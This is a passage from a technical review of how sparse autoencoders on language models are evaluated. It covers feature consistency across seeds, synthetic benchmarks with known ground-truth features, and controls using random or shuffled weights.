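Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the initial weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. After they trained seven more with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap was lowest in the largest model tested, Llama 3 8B, where two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

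These dictionaries are still clearly related. Where the encoder and decoder matchings paired a latent with different partners, the average similarity was 0.33, about twice the chance level of 0.16 for that model and dictionary size.

Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU and Gated SAEs shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher overlap between SAEs of the same size trained on GPT-2 small, where 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Its use of ReLU SAEs helps to explain the difference. Its matching rule was also easier to satisfy, because it compared only decoders and didn't require one-to-one pairs.

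Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured consistency for individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights. For each feature $i$ of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar one:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

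They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. They also compared SAE types on the same layer:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
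| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE is the most consistent but has the worst reconstruction. Poor reconstruction can't fully explain its consistency, because the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 reconstructs about as badly and is less consistent. JumpReLU is also more consistent than TopK when both have an explained variance of 0.902, although it uses slightly more latents.

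Song and colleagues got the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M, where TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven SAE types. Their best TopK result was a PW-MCC of 0.80, against a chance level of about 0.16. They tried several settings for each type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC over three runs, so researchers should not expect 0.80 from an SAE that hasn't been tuned for consistency.

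Rarely firing latents may explain the conflicting results for ReLU SAEs. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many latents that hardly ever fired, and these contributed little to the average similarity. A latent that never fires gets little or no training signal, so it may stay close to its random starting direction, which differs between seeds. In that case, the ranking depends as much on how well each team trained its ReLU SAEs as on the design itself. Dead latents also distorted the absorption scores of SAEBench's first ReLU SAEs.

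Even within one SAE, consistency depends on how often a latent fires. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAE, the average similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 in the group that fired least often to 0.96 in the group that fired most often. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents were the least likely to have counterparts, but many of their unmatched latents fired more often than latents shared by all nine SAEs.

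### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary

A researcher who watches only the reconstruction error may stop training long before the dictionary is reproducible. In the 2026 study *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, reconstruction appeared to have converged in short training runs on stored activations, but the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do lagged behind. The International Conference on Machine Learning also lists *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, which has an identical abstract, so the two appear to be the same work and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

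Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports the same effect in a small network trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the similarity between TopK decoders kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, reaching 0.73. That was 2.44 times the chance level, so chance was about 0.30.

These results come from deliberately limited training, whereas published SAEs are usually trained on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) worked closer to that scale in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, using both SAEBench and Paulo and Belrose's rule for shared features.

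The benchmark scores barely registered the difference. One ReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.703 on autointerp after 5 million activations and 0.712 after 500 million, a gap smaller than the minimum reliable difference of 0.016 that Chanin found for that score. On RAVEL the smaller run was slightly ahead, with 0.657 against 0.641. The dictionaries changed much more:

| Activations | BatchTopK features shared with the reference | ReLU features shared with the reference |
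|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even these percentages are probably higher than a new seed would give. Ghosh and colleagues show three examples of matched latents, and two of them (latents 2782 and 1507) have the same number in both SAEs. With at least 16,384 latents, this would almost never happen unless both SAEs started from the same initial weights. Shared initial weights would also explain why, at 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents although only 2% were close matches. Latent 2782 seems to be an example of this, since it responds to the word "average" in one SAE and to mathematical formatting in the other, and the two versions have an average similarity below 0.2.

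The small-data SAEs may differ from the reference in more than the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations allow only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference, so the two statements can't both be true. The small-data SAEs may just have had fewer steps to converge.

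Google's Gemma Scope SAEs have the same limitation. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Finding similar features in two of these SAEs is therefore weak evidence that the features would reappear with a different seed.

### Missing features or different descriptions

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a smaller random sample of the data leads to the same dictionary, apart from the order of the latents, if four conditions hold: the two SAEs minimise the same loss, they have enough data, training reaches the minimum, and the minimum is unique. When two SAEs of the same design disagree, at least one of the last three conditions failed, and what a researcher can conclude depends on which ones failed.

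More training data doesn't seem to be enough to make SAEs recover the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the instability to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can get stuck. On this view, each SAE misses features that another seed would have found. Their example is a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted its firing with 86.5% accuracy, yet its closest counterpart in the SAE trained from the other seed had a similarity of only 0.10. In the 2026 version of their paper, they suggest that the problem is worse for TopK SAEs because their activation function is discontinuous.

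The minimum may also not be unique. Suppose part of a model's activation varies freely within a plane, for example because the angle represents a colour's hue. One SAE has three latents in this plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either SAE can perfectly reconstruct any point in the plane as a sum of at most two of its latents. But each direction is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other SAE, so the best match has a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the SAEs share no features. If the model instead used three separate features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, only the first SAE would be right, and the second would need two latents instead of one to represent each feature.

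Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability is of this kind. Individual unstable features rarely reappear, but as a group they occupy similar regions of activation space in every run. In a synthetic test with 32 dimensions, the researchers placed 80 features in general positions and 20 more in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

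This test resembles GPT-2 only loosely. The synthetic plane takes up 2 of 32 dimensions, while the unstable features in GPT-2 have an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they spread over) of about 60% of the total. Even a random subspace of that size would contain, on average, 60% of a direction's squared length, so some overlap between seeds is guaranteed. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

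Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable features also fire on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable ones) and more often respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Features that vary between runs aren't just noise, however. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often across runs, and after brief training these reconstructed almost as well as ordinary ones. With further training, some of the features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that some unstable directions help lower the loss. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* reaches a similar conclusion from theory, deriving seed-dependent solutions from the goal of sparse reconstruction without attributing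 them to limited data.

### Whether there is one correct dictionary

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into simpler ones. They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes on the same layer.

One test of completeness is to insert latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. Other latents made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already had.

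"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether SAE latents are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken down into simpler ones, by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four out of 2,304 simpler directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

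This is good evidence that larger SAEs combine concepts, as SAE B did with "red triangle", but it doesn't show that the parts are the model's real features. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest may be specific to Einstein, and the model might well have a feature for him in addition to features for scientists and Germans.

The same SAEs also show that agreement across seeds doesn't make a dictionary canonical. Even when 94% of latents have a counterpart in another SAE of the same size, changing the size produces new latents and different combinations of old ones. A high PW-MCC shows that the chosen settings reliably produce similar dictionaries, but other reasonable settings may reliably produce different ones.

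Song and colleagues are more optimistic, citing a theorem that if two dictionaries both reconstruct the data exactly with $k$ active latents per input, they must be the same apart from order and scale. The theorem assumes that the data is sufficiently varied and that no two combinations of $k$ latents in a dictionary give the same output. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE pushes it towards these conditions. But real SAEs leave some variance unexplained, and the theorem doesn't establish how similar two imperfect dictionaries must be.

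*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* also makes a practical argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. If features change from run to run, researchers have to reinterpret them for each new SAE and can't easily check claims about a particular latent. Even if SAE features are only a useful way of dividing up activations, the paper argues, the division is more useful when it is stable. The 2026 version asks researchers to report consistency as standard, alongside reconstruction. Some SAE designers already aim for consistency. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports better consistency than Matryoshka SAEs, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses consistency across seeds as one of its three main criteria.

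### Why consistency does not settle validity

Consistent features can still be wrong. In the toy model, the "red triangle" latent gave a lower training loss, so training might produce it from every seed. Features can also be perfectly consistent without being learned. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with frozen random decoders, and two such decoders would match exactly if they were initialized from the same seed.

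Checking consistency across seeds revealed one failure that autointerp can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable across seeds, although many latents still had descriptions that predicted their firing well. A dictionary that changes completely with the seed is therefore a warning sign, at least if the SAE was trained long enough to converge.

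Inconsistency is harder to interpret, because SAEs that have found the true features can still disagree. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, SAEs with 160 latents scored 0.95 against a true dictionary of 80 features but only 0.77 against one another. The first score counts only the best match for each of the 80 true features, while the second, PW-MCC, also includes the 80 spare latents, which can learn different directions on each run.

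How much consistency a researcher needs depends on her goal. If she wants a latent that detects toxic text, it only has to work in the SAE she will use, whether or not another seed would have produced it. If she claims that the model itself has a certain feature, a latent that appears in only one run out of ten is poor evidence. Even a latent that appears in all ten could be one of several valid descriptions, which is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends presenting SAE features as one approximate decomposition rather than as the model's true features.

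## Tests on synthetic data with known features

A score can be repeatable and separate different designs of sparse autoencoder (SAE) without measuring feature quality. To check, researchers generate artificial activations from features they chose, train SAEs on those activations and compare each score with how well the SAEs recovered the features. Most early synthetic models were small, some with fewer than ten features, and researchers usually built a new one for each paper.

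### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard synthetic model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a unit vector. The vectors start random and a short optimisation pushes them apart, but they still overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

The program generates each activation in four steps:

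1. For each feature, it draws a random number from a normal distribution and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. For a feature that should fire on 1% of activations, the threshold is 2.33. The draws are slightly correlated, so some features fire together more often than they would by chance.
2. It applies a hierarchy. A child feature stays on only if its parent is on, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". If several children of one parent are on, the program keeps one at random.
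3. It draws a strength for each remaining feature, usually around 4 or 5, and makes a child stronger when its parent is strong.
4. It multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds the results together and adds a small constant vector.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees. Each has one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, which makes 10,880 features. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. Firing rates follow a power law, from 40% for the most common feature down to 0.05% for the rarest, and on average 34 features are active at once. The published settings imply a typical correlation of only about ±0.05 between two features' draws in the first step, so most of the dependence between features comes from the hierarchy.

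Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features in the synthetic data. They believe SAEs trained on real language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

### What GT-MCC and GT-F1 measure

GT-MCC, the ground-truth mean correlation coefficient, compares an SAE's dictionary with the true feature directions. It uses the same one-to-one matching as PW-MCC, but pairs latents with true features instead of with another SAE's latents:

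$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |\,d_j \cdot f_i\,|$$

Here $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$ and $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, both of length one. The SAE has $m$ latents and the model has $N$ features. A perfect SAE scores 1, and random directions would score about 0.15.

GT-F1 measures whether latents fire when, and only when, their matching features are present. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction is closest to its own, then averages the detectors' F1 scores.

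F1 and GT-MCC can disagree as L0 rises. Suppose a feature is present in 100 of 10,000 activations and a latent's direction matches the feature's exactly. At a low L0, the latent fires on 80 of those 100 and on 20 others, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. At a higher L0, it fires on 95 of the 100 and on 95 others. Recall rises to 0.95, but precision drops to 0.50 and F1 to 0.66. The latent contributes 1.0 to GT-MCC in both cases, because its direction still matches the feature's.

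The synthetic SAEs behave the same way. In Chanin's audit, GT-F1 fell steadily between an L0 of 15 and 45 for four of five SAE types and peaked at about 25 to 30 for Matryoshka SAEs. GT-MCC rose slightly or levelled off. An SAE with 4,096 latents can't represent all 34 features active on average, so it makes sense that its best L0 for detection is below 34.

GT-MCC also fails to detect when latents are paired with the wrong decoder directions. Its matching ignores the order of the latents, so shuffling the decoder directions among them leaves the score unchanged. The same shuffle would sharply lower GT-F1, because each latent would be scored as a detector for the wrong feature.

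No SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained was close to perfect. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a GT-F1 of about 0.88. Supervised linear classifiers trained directly on the activations reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain enough information to detect those features more accurately than the SAEs do.

### Synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR

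Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this synthetic model: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs, each at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explains most of what is left of the activation. He also built a perfect SAE by hand from the 4,096 most frequent features, so its GT-MCC and GT-F1 are both 1. He then created synthetic tasks for three of the scores:

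- For sparse probing, 92 tasks test whether a classifier can tell from a few latents that a feature is present, or a logical combination of two or three features. The combinations represent human concepts that a model might divide up. For example, "the letter L" could be "capital L or lowercase l".
- For TPP, 60 groups of four sibling features take the place of the professions.
- For SCR, 9 to 12 pairs of concepts from different trees take the place of profession and gender. The number depends on the random seed.

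Chanin included tasks on features that the SAEs are too small to learn, as negative controls. He assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, and calls the other 12,288 "out-of-sae". He thinks a score computed on these features shouldn't track the quality of the SAE. SCR has no such control, because the rarer features almost never occur together.

The table gives rank correlations between each score and the two measures of true quality across the 35 trained SAEs. Each cell lists the correlations at $k$ = 1, 4 and 16 for sparse probing, and at $N$ = 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

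| Score and task | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one held feature | +0.70 / +0.76 / +0.49 | +0.31 / +0.46 / −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combination of held features | +0.48 / +0.68 / +0.87 | +0.47 / +0.37 / +0.51 |
| Sparse probing, held and missing features combined | +0.55 / +0.65 / +0.82 | +0.52 / +0.45 / +0.46 |
| Sparse probing, one missing feature | +0.01 / +0.23 / +0.19 | −0.35 / −0.58 / −0.37 |
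| Sparse probing, combination of missing features | −0.29 / −0.41 / −0.22 | −0.25 / −0.53 / −0.53 |
| TPP, held features | −0.03 / +0.46 / +0.60 | −0.69 / −0.57 / −0.49 |
| TPP, missing features | +0.42 / +0.75 / +0.71 | −0.03 / +0.36 / +0.25 |
| SCR, held features | +0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 | +0.41 / −0.34 / −0.42 |

With 35 SAEs, a correlation would fall outside ±0.33 by chance about 5% of the time. Some of these values may come from fewer SAEs. In the related plots, Chanin used all 35 only for $k$ = 16, TPP top-10, and SCR top-10, top-50 and top-500, and 15 for the other settings.

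Sparse probing does best. It correlates with GT-MCC at every setting for features the SAE has learned, and is mostly unaffected by missing ones, as it should be. Oddly, it agrees better with GT-MCC than with GT-F1, even though it never uses the decoder and GT-MCC measures only the decoder. Chanin attributes this to both sparse probing and GT-MCC tolerating latents that fire too often. The correlation also depends on the encoder and decoder improving together during training.

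Sparse probing also saturates. At $k$ = 16, almost every trained SAE detects single held features with over 99% accuracy, even though their GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. The ranking therefore depends on differences of less than one percentage point. This may be less of a problem on real models, where accuracy is much lower. Chanin built only one synthetic version of sparse probing, so these results don't show whether sae-probes is more valid than the original.

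TPP top-10 has no correlation with GT-MCC on features the SAE holds, and a strongly negative correlation with GT-F1 on those features. At every setting, TPP tracks GT-MCC better on features the SAE is supposed to lack than on features it holds. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to latents that mix the two kinds of features.

SAEs with better features tend to score higher on SCR at top-10 but lower at top-500. Even at top-10, the perfect SAE scores below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

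Chanin doesn't explain SCR's reversal, but the fixed $N$ is a plausible cause. In his tasks, the unwanted concept is one feature or a combination of two. In a perfect SAE, only a few latents can carry that concept, including those for its parent features, so most of the 500 latents that SCR switches off are unrelated to it. Switching off each unrelated latent removes a whole feature, while in a worse SAE, other latents still hold parts of that feature. Switching off too many latents would therefore do the most damage to the best SAEs.

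### Changing the batch size and the synthetic model

SCR's agreement with true quality also depends on how the suite trains its probes. Chanin varied the batch size while keeping everything else the same, including $N$ = 10:

| Probe batch size | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.72 | +0.65 |
| 16 (default) | +0.79 | +0.70 |
| 32 | +0.70 | +0.61 |
| 64 | +0.54 | +0.49 |

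These values are not comparable with the +0.65 in the main results, because they come from a single seed and include the perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged SAEs. The default batch size happens to work best here, but a researcher who raised it to 64 to save time would get a noticeably worse score without warning.

Chanin also repeated the tests on three altered versions of the synthetic model. Features vary more in strength in the first, fire half as often in the second, and fire 1.5 times as often in the third. He trained five new SAEs on each version. The correlations below are with GT-MCC, at $k$ = 16 for sparse probing and top-10 for the other two scores. The TPP rows also include the perfect SAE and the damaged ones.

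| Score | Original | More variable strength | Half the firing rate | 1.5 times the firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | +0.90 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Sparse probing, one held feature | +0.49 | +0.90 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| TPP, held features | +0.18 | +0.75 | +0.65 | +0.77 |
| TPP, missing features | +0.38 | −0.03 | +0.17 | +0.18 |

SCR and sparse probing have equally wide ranges of correlations, but Chanin treats SCR's range, from +0.90 to −0.10, as a major failure and recommends sparse probing. He attributes sparse probing's correlation of zero in one version of the model to an irregular relationship between GT-MCC and L0 in that version, but makes no similar allowance for SCR. Five SAEs are also too few to measure a rank correlation well. Random orderings of five items have rank correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5, so neither score's range is good evidence that its validity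 changes.

The results for TPP are better than Chanin's summary suggests. In all three altered models, TPP agrees with GT-MCC on held features and is mostly unaffected by missing ones, the opposite of the result in the original model. But the extra SAEs in these rows make the correlations hard to interpret. Any reasonable score should rank the perfect SAE at the top and the SAEs with random weights at the bottom, which raises the correlation even if the score doesn't distinguish between the trained SAEs. Another SAE has a shuffled decoder, which lowers the correlation because it should ruin the SAE's TPP without changing its GT-MCC. The altered models therefore don't show that TPP is reliable, but they weaken the claim that it has no relation to quality.

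### How the wrong L0 rewards the wrong features

Differences in L0 alone could produce some of these correlations. GT-MCC tends to rise with L0 and GT-F1 tends to fall, so a score that responded only to L0 would correlate positively with the first and negatively with the second. TPP top-500 shows this pattern on held features, with correlations of +0.60 and −0.49. TPP also rises with L0 on real models, as Karvonen and colleagues found. Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either measure, so a score that only rewarded high L0 might pass. SCR top-10 and sparse probing on combinations of features correlate positively with both measures, which L0 can't easily explain. Correlations across the five SAE types at the same L0 would be a cleaner test, but Chanin doesn't report them.

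L0 also affects which features an SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that if L0 is too low, the training loss favours latents that mix features which tend to occur together. The reason is easy to see with two features at right angles, "France" along $(1, 0)$ and "food" along $(0, 1)$. Half of the texts are about France only, and the other half are about French food. The SAE may use only one latent per text:

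- With the correct "France" latent, the error is 0 on the first kind of text and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.50.
- With a mixed latent along $(0.8, 0.6)$, the errors are 0.36 and 0.04, for an average of 0.20.

A latent that mixes the two features is wrong, but it gives a lower loss than the correct dictionary when the SAE can use only one latent at a time. If the SAE could use two latents when both features were present, the correct dictionary would have no error.

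In a larger experiment with 50 features, an average of 11 were active at once. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the correct features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore choose the trained SAE over the correct one.

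Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. Training that started with a high L0 and lowered it to 11 still led to the correct features, but starting too low and raising it left many features wrong.

Training can even make a perfect SAE worse if L0 is set too low. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started from the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8, and the SAE moved away from the correct features as it trained. SCR often fell during Chanin's training runs on Gemma-2-2B, where the SAEs had an L0 of 50 or 100. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests an L0 of roughly 200 or more for the same layer. If that estimate is right, some of the scores may have fallen because the features were getting worse.

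The estimate comes from an indirect check, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, so this average should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was on the 50-feature data. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing scores peaked at around the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the minimum can be broad and that the check is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. Its agreement with sparse probing is only moderately reassuring, because sparse probing is also a proxy.

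### A harder test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues got much worse results from a synthetic model with no hierarchy or correlation. They placed 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so a failure could not be due to a small dictionary or a wrong L0. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent.

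In the first version, all features fired equally often. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8.

In the second version, firing rates varied widely, from about 6% down to once in 300,000 activations. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Because these percentages count rare and common features equally, they overstate how much the SAEs missed on a typical input. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent ones, the 7–9% would account for 50–59% of all feature firings, and TopK's 43% for almost 99%.

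The researchers chose 32 features per dimension because real SAEs often have at least that many latents per dimension. But the difficulty of recovering the features also depends on how many are active at once. In compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a rule of thumb is that finding which $k$ of $m$ features are active takes on the order of $k \ln(m/k)$ measurements. With 20 of 3,200 features active, that is 20 × ln(160) ≈ 102, and the model has only 100 dimensions.

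| Setting | Dimensions | Features | Active | k ln(m/k) | Dimensions ÷ k ln(m/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 101 | 1.0 |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, if its features were like the latents of an SAE with L0 = 160 | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 981 | 2.3 |

The rule leaves out a constant factor, so a ratio of 1.0 doesn't mark an exact limit, but the first setting is clearly the most crowded. The last row describes one of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B. The true number of features in Gemma is unknown.

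The crowding is a particular problem for an SAE's encoder, which takes one linear readout per latent. If every active feature has a strength of 1, the readout of an absent feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45. Around 40 absent features will then have readouts above 1, as will about half of the 20 present features. An encoder aligned with the true directions would therefore often choose the wrong latents. In SynthSAEBench the standard deviation is about 0.21, so an absent feature almost never reaches 1.

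TopK's 99.9% shows that, with equal firing rates, the activations contained enough information to identify nearly every direction, so the other three SAEs failed because of how they were trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is only a guess, and a slightly puzzling one, because the number of active features varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK can adapt to this variation, unlike TopK. The 99.9% refers only to decoder directions. Given the noise in the readouts, even the TopK SAE must often fire the wrong latents, so its equivalent of GT-F1 would probably be much lower.

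High explained variance is weak evidence of correct features when so many directions share so few dimensions. The closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with any given activation. Subtracting the activation's component along that direction leaves 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the squared length. After 20 such steps, only about 0.84²⁰ ≈ 3% would remain. An encoder that chose its latents this way could reconstruct almost everything without a single correct feature. A linear encoder is less flexible, but explaining 71% of the variance still doesn't show that it found the right features.

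Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents this way, and on SynthSAEBench they had the best reconstruction but poor GT-MCC and GT-F1, the two measures of true quality. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, the SAEs' explained variance rose while both measures fell.

### How far the results apply to real models

The two synthetic models also rank SAEs differently. Matryoshka SAEs are the best on SynthSAEBench and among the worst on Korznikov and colleagues' data. One likely reason is that Matryoshka SAEs are designed for a hierarchy of features, from general to specific, which covers two thirds of SynthSAEBench's features and is absent from the other model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs stayed ahead after most changes to the synthetic model, including a deeper hierarchy, but the paper doesn't report a test without any hierarchy.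 Nobody knows how hierarchical a real language model's features are, so the Matryoshka SAEs' advantage depends partly on an assumption about those features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench results carry over to language models because the benchmark reproduces patterns seen in them. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on feature quality despite poor reconstruction, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well. But some of the evidence for these patterns comes from SAEBench, so using SynthSAEBench to judge whether SAEBench is valid is partly circular.

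They describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Every feature is a single direction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails here is very unlikely to work on a real model. This argument holds only if the synthetic data is easier in every respect that matters. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that realistic correlations would only make their task harder. But SAEs did far better on SynthSAEBench than on their data, even though SynthSAEBench has both correlation and hierarchy, probably because its features are less crowded. An SAE can therefore fail on synthetic data because of a setting that real models don't share.

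A score that tracks GT-MCC on synthetic data could still fail on a real model. Some features of language models may not be single directions. For example, models seem to represent some concepts as circles. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also concede that they don't know how to set the number of features, the strength of correlations or the depth of the hierarchy, and that real models may have properties nobody has thought to include. The score could also fail because its text datasets are badly chosen.

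Two other approaches use real trained networks for which researchers know some of what the network represents. In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues evaluated SAEs on models trained on chess and Othello. The rules of the game determine the state of the board after every move, so researchers can check whether latents correspond to facts such as which piece is on a square. Because the network learned its own representations, this test avoids the assumptions of a synthetic model. But the network may have features that a description of the board doesn't list. For example, it might represent a threat to the king directly, and finding that feature would not raise an SAE's score on a test that only covers pieces on squares.

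Makelov, Lange and Nanda instead built supervised dictionaries for a language task in which the model must identify the indirect object of a sentence. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the correct continuation is "Mary". Researchers can label the relevant properties, such as which name appears twice, and use the labels to find directions in the model's activations. They can then compare an SAE's dictionary with these directions, whereas board states provide only labels. The comparison depends on whether researchers chose the properties the model uses, and it covers one narrow task.

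## Controls with random, frozen or shuffled weights

Researchers can test a benchmark on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that are known to be poor, even though they can't build a dictionary that is known to be correct for a real language model. They can train an SAE on a network that has learned nothing, fix half of an SAE at random values, or shuffle an SAE's parts after training. If such a control scores about as well as a normal SAE, we can't conclude from the score that the normal one is good.

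Suppose 90% of good SAEs and 80% of poor ones score above 0.7 on some test. If a researcher thinks an SAE has a 50% chance of being good, a score above 0.7 should raise her estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%. If only 10% of poor SAEs scored that high, the same result would raise it to 90%. She can't know which case she is in until she has scored some poor SAEs.

A control is useful only if it is poor in the respect that the test measures. Sparse probing doesn't use the decoder, so an SAE with a well-trained encoder should do well on it even if its decoder is random. Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments below arises because some of their controls don't meet this condition. Even a score that separates trained SAEs from random ones might fail to rank two decent SAEs.

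### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals
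- the same, but with the original embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and output weights left in place
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurs

The noise version is a negative control. It gives a word a different vector at every occurrence, so the activations have almost no consistent relation to the text, and no description of a latent should predict when it fires.

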